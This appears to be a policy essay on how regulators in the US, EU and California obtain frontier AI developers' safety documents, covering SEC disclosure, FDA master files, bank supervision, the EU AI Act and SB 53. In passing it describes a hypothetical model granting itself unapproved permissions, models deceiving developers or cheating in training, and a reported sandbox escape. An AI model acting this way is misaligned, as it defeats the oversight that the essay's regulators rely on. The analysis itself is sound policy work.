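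Candour can also expose a company to legal risk. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk may be used against it in court. A company's lawyers can respond by describing every conceivable danger in general terms, which protects the company but leaves a regulator with little to investigate. Shareholders who dislike what they read can sell, but at Anthropic they can't outvote the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

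The SEC could still ask for technical papers. It already requires mining companies with material properties to file a technical report summary prepared by a qualified expert, because investors can't judge a mine without one. The SEC could argue that investors also need a frontier developer's test results to judge the company. But it would first have to write a rule, which it would design for investors.

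### How a master file works

When a hospital device runs on another company's AI model, the device maker has to satisfy the FDA about how the model works, but the supplier doesn't want to show the device maker how it was made. The FDA solved this problem decades ago for makers of plastics, coatings and drug ingredients with the master file, a set of confidential technical documents that a supplier submits directly to the agency.

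A developer would compile a file on one version of its model, describing how it trained and tested the model, what kind of data it used and how it controls changes. The developer would send the file to the FDA's device centre, which would number and store it. Nobody would review the file at this stage, and the FDA would never approve it.

A device maker then decides to build the model into a monitor that warns nurses of sepsis, and asks the developer for permission to rely on the file. The developer writes a letter of authorization informing the FDA that the company may refer to the file, or to named parts of it. The device maker includes the letter in its own application, along with its own information about what the monitor is for, how it was tested on patients, and what happens when it is wrong.

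If an FDA reviewer finds the master file's description of the training data too thin, the FDA raises the problem with the developer, who answers the FDA directly. The FDA tells the device maker only that the file has a deficiency, so the device maker may wait months for clearance without ever learning what the FDA asked. When a second company wants to use the same model, the developer writes another letter authorizing the FDA to consult the existing file.

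Master files suit frontier AI documentation well. The developer sends its papers directly to a public body under a legal promise of confidentiality, and its customer can't leak them because it never sees them. The developer needs no licence. FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software has long offered master files to vendors who want to keep their source code and specifications from device makers, so regulators wouldn't need a new legal instrument.

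No developer of a general-purpose model is publicly known to have used the route, though one may have filed without announcing it, since suppliers have no duty to do so. There has also been little demand. In October 2023 the FDA said it had not yet authorised any device powered by a large language model. The products built on large pretrained models that it has cleared since then have tended to use specialised medical models, which their makers can describe without outside help.

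A frontier developer also has little reason to submit a master file, which is optional. It can decline to support medical uses at all and say so in its terms of service. If it does submit a file, it has to keep it current. Developers replace their models every few months, but a device maker wants the version it tested to stay unchanged for years. The FDA can approve some planned changes in advance, but the device maker has to describe them, and it can't describe an update that the developer hasn't yet decided on.

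Even a complete master file would cover only what the FDA needs to judge whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use. A developer assembling a file for a sepsis monitor would rightly leave out its chemical weapons tests as irrelevant. The FDA will often have no jurisdiction over a chatbot that people ask for medical advice if the company selling it makes no medical claims for it.

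### Banks and the companies behind them

Bank supervisors come closest to having a general power over technology suppliers. Under the 1962 Bank Service Company Act, when a bank has an outside company perform certain services for it, the federal banking agencies may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator of the arrangement within 30 days, so the regulator learns about the supplier without the supplier having to register.

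The Act's list of services was written with cheque sorting in mind, but it ends with "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions", which could well include a model that reads loan files for a bank. The agencies already jointly examine the largest technology suppliers on a regular cycle and give a version of the report to each supplier's bank customers.

Financial regulators with authority over outside suppliers have not always obtained the documents they sought. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon office in Virginia to look at its cloud business. Amazon let them read certain papers on its own laptops, with an employee watching, and they left without any documents. The gap is larger for credit unions, because their federal regulator's authority over outside suppliers lapsed at the end of 2001 and Congress has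 not restored it.

No federal agency is publicly known to have examined OpenAI or Anthropic under the Act. Which company counts as the service company depends on the contract. If a bank buys access to a model from the developer, it is the developer. Many firms instead get models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The bank then reports the cloud company as its supplier, and the developer supplies the cloud company. Examiners can ask the cloud company how it isolates the bank's data and what happens if a data centre fails, but it may know little more than the bank does about how the model was trained.

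Klarman and Conner would go further with the cloud companies and have the government designate them as "systemically important financial market utilities" under the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law passed after the 2008 crisis. The Federal Reserve would then supervise them. The proposal fits how banks now run their computers, but the statute defines such a utility as anyone who operates a system for transferring, clearing or settling financial transactions among institutions. Amazon would argue that renting servers to a clearing house is different from running one. Even if the designation succeeded, the Federal Reserve would gain authority over the cloud company but not over the AI developer.

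European Union law sets out these powers more explicitly. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and investment firms to keep a register of all their contracts with technology suppliers and report on it to their supervisors every year. The three EU financial authorities use those registers to decide which suppliers to designate as critical to the financial system. A lead overseer can then demand documents from a designated supplier, investigate it and inspect its premises. A supplier that refuses can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply, for up to six months.

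DORA does rely on a register, but AI developers' customers fill it in. A developer that sold to many European banks would appear there even if it had never contacted a regulator.

The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. Its 19 names included the European cloud companies of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also make AI models, so the overseer has some direct access to three developers. It has that access because banks depend on their data centres, and its job is to make sure that payments still clear when something breaks. A supplier left off the list may ask to be added. A developer might do this to reassure customers in finance, but it has limited reason to volunteer for inspections.

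The UK's regime for critical third parties works similarly. The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then require information and incident reports from a designated supplier, commission an expert review, and ultimately stop it from serving financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers and urged it to name the critical AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026. No developer is publicly known to have been designated for its models alone, in the UK or under DORA.

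### Asking the bank what it knows

Regulators can also reach AI documentation through a bank's duty to understand the models it uses. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set out this duty in 2011 guidance. Under the guidance, a bank should keep an inventory of its models, have them independently tested, and record their limitations. When it buys a model, it should get evidence from the vendor of how the model was built and which tests it passed. If the vendor won't share the code, the bank should rely more on its own testing.

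That guidance gave banks a reason to demand developers' documents and examiners a reason to ask whether the banks had obtained them. The agencies replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance keeps the broad approach for conventional models but excludes generative and agentic AI because, the agencies said, they are new and changing quickly. Banks must still manage the risks of any technology they use, and separate guidance from 2023 covers relations with outside suppliers, so examiners can still ask about a chatbot. But the model guidance, which dealt most directly with what developers should show their customers, no longer covers frontier developers' models.

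Bargaining power also limits this route. A large bank can get a confidential briefing and some security reports, but a savings bank with four branches gets only the same system card as everybody else. If an examiner criticises the savings bank for knowing too little about how the model was trained, the bank can't fix the problem.

### One model, two customers

Suppose a developer listed on Nasdaq sells the same model to a bank in Ohio and a device maker in Minnesota. The bank accesses the model through a cloud provider and uses it to summarise loan applications. The device maker has built a fixed version into a sepsis monitor, and the developer has voluntarily lodged a master file, which is unusual. This is roughly what the two supervisors would see in their ordinary work.

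| Record | Bank examiner | FDA reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical description | What the developer or the cloud provider gave the bank | The parts of the master file that bear on the monitor |
| Training and compute record | Little or nothing | A description of the training data; no reason to ask about total compute |
| Evaluation results | The bank's own tests on loan files, and any accuracy tests it got from the developer | Tests of the monitor on patients, and tests in the master file relevant to them |
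| Safety framework | The published version | The published version |
| Internal-use risk assessments | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incident record | Outages and security breaches that affect the bank | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving the monitor |

Suppose that in April the developer's testers find that the next version of the model gives real help with a difficult step in growing a pathogen. In May, a copy of the model working on the company's own research gives itself permissions that nobody had approved. In June, the developer updates the version the bank uses, and the new version starts to misread dates in scanned documents.

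The bank examiner may hear about the problem with the dates. If the update had knocked the service out for four hours or more, bank rules would have required the supplier to alert the bank as soon as possible, and the bank would have had 36 hours to tell its regulator once it decided that the disruption was serious enough. A model that stays online and gets worse triggers neither requirement, so the examiner depends on the bank noticing the problem and writing it down. The FDA reviewer hears nothing about it, because the monitor still runs the old version. But if the old version had the same fault, and the monitor had been misreading the times of blood tests, the FDA would need to know what the bank had found. Confidentiality law would determine whether the two agencies could share it.

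Neither the April pathogen result nor the May permissions incident would reach the medical or financial regulators. The pathogen result concerns a model that no customer has yet, and the permissions incident happened inside the developer's own network without affecting a loan or a patient. SEC staff might eventually read a sentence about either one if the company's lawyers thought a reasonable investor would want to know, and could then use Rule 418 to ask for the underlying report. A developer that had stayed private, as OpenAI has so far, wouldn't have to give investors even that brief disclosure.

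The gap is widest before a model is released, when regulators have no medical device built on it to clear and no bank using it to examine. If a company keeps its best model for its own researchers, neither kind of review may ever happen.

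## The case for documents produced on request, as in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act specifies what developers of general-purpose AI models must document and gives a public office the right to request that documentation. Both provisions matter because a regulator cannot read a safety file that the developer never wrote, or demand one without a legal right to it.

Officials in Brussels know what to ask for because EU law names the documents a developer must write, and a developer that never wrote one has already broken the law. An FTC lawyer drafting an order to an AI company, by contrast, has to guess which records it keeps, and a company that never tested for some danger can truthfully reply that it has no results. EU officials can also keep the volume of documents to what they have time to read, which is harder when filings arrive on a timetable.

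The EU had to pass a new law to gain the power to demand documents from model developers. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and this power took effect only on August 2, 2026, more than five years later. By contrast, BIS sent out its survey 88 days after an executive order. But the EU's power has no sunset clause, and a new officeholder cannot cancel it on taking office.

As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), companies don't need a regulator's approval before they put an AI system on the EU market. In most cases they judge for themselves whether they comply with the rules.

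### What the developer must write down

The European Commission's text of Article 53 requires every provider (roughly, a company that develops a model and markets it under its own name) to keep technical documentation. Prighter's *Annex XI*, a compliance company's copy of the relevant annex, lists the minimum contents. The provider must describe the model's architecture and number of parameters, the computing power and energy used in training, and the data, including where it came from and how the provider filtered it. The provider must also explain its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, which a system card seldom does.

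The annex also requires providers of models with systemic risk to give a detailed account of their evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, of red-teaming and fine-tuning. A model normally enters this class once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing models in the class.

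The annex therefore covers the technical description, the training and compute record and the evaluation results. It doesn't mention safety frameworks, internal-use risk assessments or incident records. Some of that material falls under Article 55 of the Act, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website. The article requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

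Two features of the rules could leave regulators with little documentation. Providers need only give the annex information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and providers and officials will disagree about what is appropriate. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the technical file unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. However, the Commission can amend the annex through a delegated act, a kind of secondary rule, without reopening the statute. This partly answers the objection that a law listing particular documents will soon be out of date.

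A provider can also dispute a model's classification. When it notifies the Commission that the model has met the threshold, it may argue that the model is unusual and poses no systemic risk. If the argument fails, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, if the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons.

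The Commission's power to request documents about an unreleased model is less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer's lawyers would cite that exclusion first. The Commission could reply that notification can fall due before training ends, that Article 55 covers risks stemming from a model's development, and that, under the Act's preamble, systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to internal use when a model runs processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the Union. The rules might or might not cover a model that only helps a company's own researchers build the next model.

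### From a request to a fine

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, to ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The Act doesn't say how many days a provider has to reply, so the Commission can set a shorter deadline after a break-in than for a routine check.

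Most providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a model there. The Commission can therefore send its request to that representative even when the company has no European office.

In one respect this power is narrower than Section 705 or the FTC's power to order special reports, because the Commission can normally use it only to check compliance with the Act. The exception is a request on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who may need information for their own tasks. The power also applies only to providers, so Article 91 does not require an outside tester who saw a model fail, or a cloud company that hosted the training run, to hand over anything.

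Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model when the documents leave it unable to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks. It must first consult the board of member-state representatives. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API (the interface that lets other software use the model) or access to the source code. Neither article mentions entering a developer's offices.

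In July 2026 the European Commission set the scope of that access. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, covers the model's weights, the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. Officials can ask for everything the provider's own employees can see. They can also make the provider stop logging the officials' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation, because the provider could otherwise learn the test questions and train the next version to pass. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

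The regulation also covers data that a provider shares with the Commission in real time. The Commission decides how the provider shares it and for how long, after giving the provider a chance to suggest alternatives. Unlike a file sent on request, such a feed could let a supervisor see a fault as it happened, if someone was monitoring it.

The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The July regulation adds urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. This is the closest the system comes to licensing, but the developer can release the model unless the Commission acts first and shows grounds.

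The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for ignoring an Article 91 request at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for the other breaches it lists. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures appear elsewhere in the Act, for companies that mislead national authorities. He calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. A start-up with sales of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of its annual revenue. Both fines would far exceed the $10,000 maximum under the Defense Production Act.

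Collecting a fine would take time. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations, which may run to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can see the case file and, after a decision, ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the court may also increase it. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each new request for documents restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which would put pressure on a company that kept refusing, but unlike DORA's rules for banks' technology suppliers, it sets no daily rate.

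### How the Code turns requests into filings

The weakness of production on request is that regulators won't read the documents if they never ask for them. The EU has partly dealt with this through its voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to send the AI Office several documents without being asked.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, limits its safety and security chapter to providers of systemic-risk models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the independent experts who chaired the drafting said they expected the chapter to concern about 5 to 15 companies. The law firm Covington's summary, *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), lists a "Safety and Security Model Report" for each model among the chapter's commitments. The report explains which systemic risks the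 developer identified, how it analysed them and what it did about them.

Each signatory first writes a company-wide framework and reviews it at least once a year. It then files a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a signatory acting in good faith may send the report up to 15 business days late. The public could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the supervisor has a full report. A signatory must update the report if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

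Developers outside the Code owe much less unless somebody asks:

| Document | Provider relying on the Act alone | Signatory of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the threshold | Within two weeks | Within two weeks |
| Technical file | On request | On request; old versions kept for ten years |
| Safety framework | On request, if the provider has one | Unredacted, within five business days of confirming it |
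| Risk assessment of a model | On request | In the Model Report, by release or up to 15 business days later |
| Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days, then regular updates |

Non-signatories have this lighter schedule, but they must show the Commission by some other adequate means that they comply. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, they can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and name Meta as the prominent holdout. A company in Meta's position can keep its risk assessments to itself until the Commission requests them, but it will probably receive more requests than a signatory would.

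Under Article 53 of the Act, a company that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Harmonised standards are formal technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Relying on the Code is useful to a signatory, but the AI Office can still ask whether the company did what it promised. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories receive a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply, but the Act reserves that presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards.

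The Code makes the European system fairly similar to the American state laws, which require developers to file. Unlike those laws, the Code allows a developer to withdraw. A developer that withdrew would stop filing, but the Commission would still have the right to request the same information.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Requests work worst for incidents, because an official can't ask for the record of an event without suspecting that it happened. Article 55 therefore requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents unprompted and without "undue delay", but it sets no limit in days, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code can argue about what "undue" means. The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious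 harm to health. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another law firm's summary, wrongly attributes these limits to the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Act's definition of a serious incident causes a bigger problem. It covers a malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as a death, damage to critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. The drafters had finished products in mind. If a model deceives its developers during internal work and harms nobody, the event probably doesn't count, whereas Illinois expressly covers some such cases.

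If the developer in the earlier example of the bank and the device maker had signed the Code, its April pathogen result should reach the AI Office in the Model Report around the time of release. Under the Act, the developer has no clear duty to report the May incident, when a model gave itself permissions inside the company. The AI Office could demand the logs under Article 91, but it would first need a whistleblower's tip or some other reason to ask.

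Gardhouse and colleagues identify two more weaknesses. First, developers have to report an incident when they can establish a causal link to the model, which is difficult when an AI agent combines one company's model with another's tools and a third's settings. Second, the Act expressly requires an authority to take measures after a serious incident only for high-risk systems. For models, the Commission may act but doesn't have to.

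### The first requests

The Commission used its new power almost at once. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. A Commission spokesman said the requests covered the companies' safety and security measures and how they trained their models. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

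The letters went out within 24 days, sooner than some lawyers might have predicted. The law firm Wilson Sonsini had pointed to a recent FAQ in which the AI Office called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool and reserved formal powers for concerns the dialogues failed to resolve. In May, Christoph had suggested writing to every signatory of the Code, to make requests routine and expose gaps early. The Commission seems to have gone further, since some letters went to companies that had not signed, unless the number of signatories had grown well beyond 24. If the chairs' estimate still holds, at least half went to companies with no model in the systemic-risk class.

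The letters show that a supervisor with a clear legal power can question developers on three continents without a register of them. BIS's proposed rule would not have covered a laboratory in Paris or Hangzhou. But the number of letters is weak evidence that the supervisor can get documents. A request about "measures taken on safety" can produce raw test results or a polished summary of the system card, depending on how precisely officials word it and how hard they press for what was left out.

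Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models marketed before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This delay matters less for frontier models, because few of the most capable models from early 2025 will still be near the frontier in 2027. It matters more if an older model is widely used in other companies' products, or if its developer disputes that an updated version counts as a new model.

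### Forty people and their reading

Critics say that the AI Office can't use what it receives. Gardhouse and colleagues put its staff at 125 in late 2025, against a target of 140. The office had passed that target by the time Pisonero Hernández wrote *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, before the August powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that more than 40 of the staff worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in that unit and 200 working on the whole Act. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

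Low pay makes it hard for the EU's AI Office to recruit senior technical staff. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the office offers them the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000 a year. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, offers $126,000 to $175,000, and METR, a private testing organisation, offers $200,000 to $340,000. Leading AI companies pay senior experts in their European offices even more. The Commission's recruitment is also slow, partly because it has to balance nationalities.

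The critics are partly right. If 30 companies each sent 300 pages, each of the safety unit's 40 members would have about 225 pages to read, which would take a few days. If 15 developers each released four models a year, the Code would produce 60 Model Reports a year, or one and a half per member, and the unit could read all of those too.

Officials would struggle to check the documents. An official who doubts a test result has to run the test again, which takes specialists, secure computers and a lot of computing power. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office will get that computing power, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers. They also note that METR has 30 employees for a narrower job, mostly measuring what models can do as autonomous agents. The AI Office's unit is now somewhat larger, but it has to cover cyberattacks,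 biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and to contend with companies' lawyers.

The AI Office also has more work than it had a year ago. Under the 2026 amendments in the European Commission's *Article 75*, it alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as well as those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The staff who read a developer's Model Report may therefore have to share time and budget with colleagues investigating that developer's chatbot.

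The AI Office has a limited number of people to read documents, so it has reason to make precise requests. It will learn more by asking one company for the full record of one test than by asking 30 companies for everything and reading the summaries. A register would lengthen the list of developers without adding anyone to read their documents.

### Where the EU does require registration

The AI Act does contain a register, but it is for a different class of technology, high-risk AI systems. Companies use these systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring or education, or as safety parts in regulated products. A European Commission FAQ confirms that providers must enter these systems in an EU database. Providers must also keep technical documentation, which under the European Commission's *Annex IV* begins with the system's intended purpose and how the current version relates to earlier ones.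 The main duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive areas and from August 2, 2028 for those inside regulated products.

Gardhouse and colleagues report that national authorities can demand full access to these systems' documentation and datasets and, under certain conditions, their source code. The authorities can also enter business premises, carry out unannounced inspections and take products apart.

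A small company's software for ranking job applicants will appear on an official register, while the frontier model it runs on may appear only on the Commission's list of systemic-risk models. This makes some sense, because officials can name most frontier developers from memory but can't know every firm in 27 countries that sells a hiring tool.

Even so, a register depends on companies recognising that they belong on it. In one study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts tried to classify 106 uses of AI under the Act and couldn't reach a firm answer for nearly 40% of them. A provider that believes its product falls outside the listed areas won't register it.

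The amended Act also connects the two systems. Suppose a Spanish authority is investigating a hiring tool that seems to mark down older applicants. The tool's seller uses another company's model and has only the documents that the model's developer gives its customers, and the developer won't tell the authority more. Under Article 75, the authority can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days, though it decides what is relevant. An American bank examiner with the same problem has no such office to ask. The Spanish authority will have little use for the procedure, however, until the high-risk rules start to apply.

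## The case for filing duties without a register, as in California

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish some documents and send others to the state without being asked, whereas EU officials have to request a developer's safety file. California keeps no list of the companies subject to these duties. The statute defines which developers it covers, and each company determines for itself whether it meets the definition.

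Supporters of this approach think a register would add a form but no safety documents. The duties bind a developer from the day it meets the law's definition, so a company can't delay them by failing to register. Filing also addresses the main weakness of production on request, because officials can learn of incidents they wouldn't have known to ask about. A state can also start quickly. SB 53 took effect 94 days after Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. New York chose nearly identical duties but added registration.

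### Who has to file

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the same 10²⁶ threshold that Illinois uses. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report when they release a model. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and tell the state about risks from their internal use of models.

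The revenue test leaves a gap. Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors, has no product, and trains a model above the threshold for its own researchers. It does not have to provide a framework or summaries of internal risk, and it publishes no release report because it never releases the model. It must still report a critical safety incident, but the act sets no fine if it fails to do so, because the civil penalty applies only to large developers.

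Outsiders can't easily check whether a private company meets the computing or revenue test, since it can keep both figures private. The legislature seems to have anticipated this. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise whether to change the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders could verify which companies are covered.

### What everyone can read

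The framework must cover ten subjects, including the large developer's use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The developer must publish and follow the framework, which makes its otherwise voluntary commitments legally binding.

But the developer chooses what to promise. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer can also change its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Until it does, outsiders might be judging the company by the old version.

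The transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer need only give its website, a way to contact it and the same basic facts about the model as in Illinois, which would all fit on half a page. Large developers must also include their risk summaries and describe the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks.

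If a developer redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What only the state sees

Large developers send quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates California's response to earthquakes and wildfires. They can choose another reasonable schedule by telling OES in writing. OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

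The act requires a summary of "any assessment" of this kind. If a company made no assessment during the quarter, it arguably has nothing to send. Its own framework largely determines how often it must make one. So when OES receives nothing from a company, officials can't tell whether the company falls outside the law, has chosen a longer schedule, has assessed nothing or is in breach.

Developers must report incidents to OES within 15 days of discovering them. The qualifying events closely match those in Illinois. Most involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but a model's deception of its developer can qualify even if no one is injured, provided it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

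When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes this as a faster report to OES, but the statute doesn't require the 24-hour report to go to OES, which could first hear of the emergency on the fifteenth day.

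| Document | Who owes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Standing; changes within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | By release | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Large developers | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | OES staff who need to know |
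| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | OES, and officials it chooses to tell |
| Warning of imminent danger | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
| Full assessments and test records | Nobody has to file them | No deadline | The developer |

### Can the state demand the full assessment?

SB 53 gives OES no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary. An official who finds a summary inadequate can send the company questions, but nothing in the act requires it to answer.

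An older law gives the attorney general, who enforces the act, a better chance of obtaining documents. California's Government Code lets the head of a state department subpoena documents when investigating matters within the department's jurisdiction, and the attorney general heads the Department of Justice. The state's Supreme Court held in 1961 that such a subpoena needs no probable cause, as long as the department has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is reasonably definite and the documents are relevant. If a company refuses, the department can ask a court to order it to comply. The director of OES, as head of a state office, might claim the same power, but no director is publicly known to have tried to use it against an AI developer.

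The attorney general could probably get the full assessment while investigating whether a summary was false or whether a developer had failed to follow its framework. That helps once someone suspects a violation, but it is a clumsy way to do the routine reading that Article 91 allows in the EU, where an official may request documents simply to check compliance. SB 53 also doesn't say how long developers must keep their internal-use assessments. Its five-year rule covers only the full versions of documents they have published, so a company could have already discarded an assessment by the time an investigator subpoenas it.

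### The reasoning behind the law

When Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, he asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on what to do instead. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), had the motto "trust but verify". It took no position on any particular bill but shaped SB 53.

The "trust" part relies on developers because they understand their models better than any official does. They also already produce much of the information for their own use, so disclosing it takes them little extra work. But they had been disclosing little. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models after release.

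The "verify" part is based on cases where companies knew about a danger and told the public something else. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is often not enough unless someone can check the claims. They recommend third-party assessment and protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers.

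SB 53 includes only some of this. It protects whistleblowers but doesn't require developers to give outside assessors access. A large developer only has to describe its approach to using third parties and say how far they were involved. A developer that used none can say so and still comply.

Bommasani and colleagues advised starting incident reporting with a tightly defined set of harms. Reporting systems in other fields had sometimes asked for too much, and they said such systems "risk drowning signal in noise". Reviewing reports also takes staff and money. They cited an estimate that a federal system for mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years. They also worried about underreporting, since some evidence from vaccine safety suggests that many people fail to report adverse reactions even when required to.

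The warning about noise is sensible for a system that takes reports from thousands of hospitals or companies, but weaker for a law that covers perhaps 15 developers. If each developer filed one report a month, OES would receive 180 a year, or about one every two days. The definition of what must be reported could therefore be much wider than California's without overwhelming anyone. It would still have to exclude trivial events, because there could be too many reports if it covered every occasion on which a model in training tried to cheat on a task.

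Bommasani and colleagues also wanted agencies to review the criteria often, and suggested giving them authority to widen the criteria as they learned. SB 53 doesn't grant that authority. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year. No agency has to review the definition of a critical safety incident, although that definition was the first to need attention.

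### The first year

The filing system wasn't ready when the law took effect. Mondaq reported in late January 2026 that OES had given only interim contact details. By May the office had a secure portal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page says developers can use it to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries. The public can also report incidents there, though OES doesn't have to review those reports.

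California has not published any figures on incident reports or internal-use summaries, or said how many developers have filed. The act requires OES to produce annual reports with anonymised information on incidents, beginning on January 1, 2027. It does not require a similar report on the summaries, so the public may never learn how many companies sent one.

The frameworks are easier to follow. Leading developers published them before the law required it, and have since strengthened some parts and weakened others. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the change and its reasons.

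The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and classed it as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

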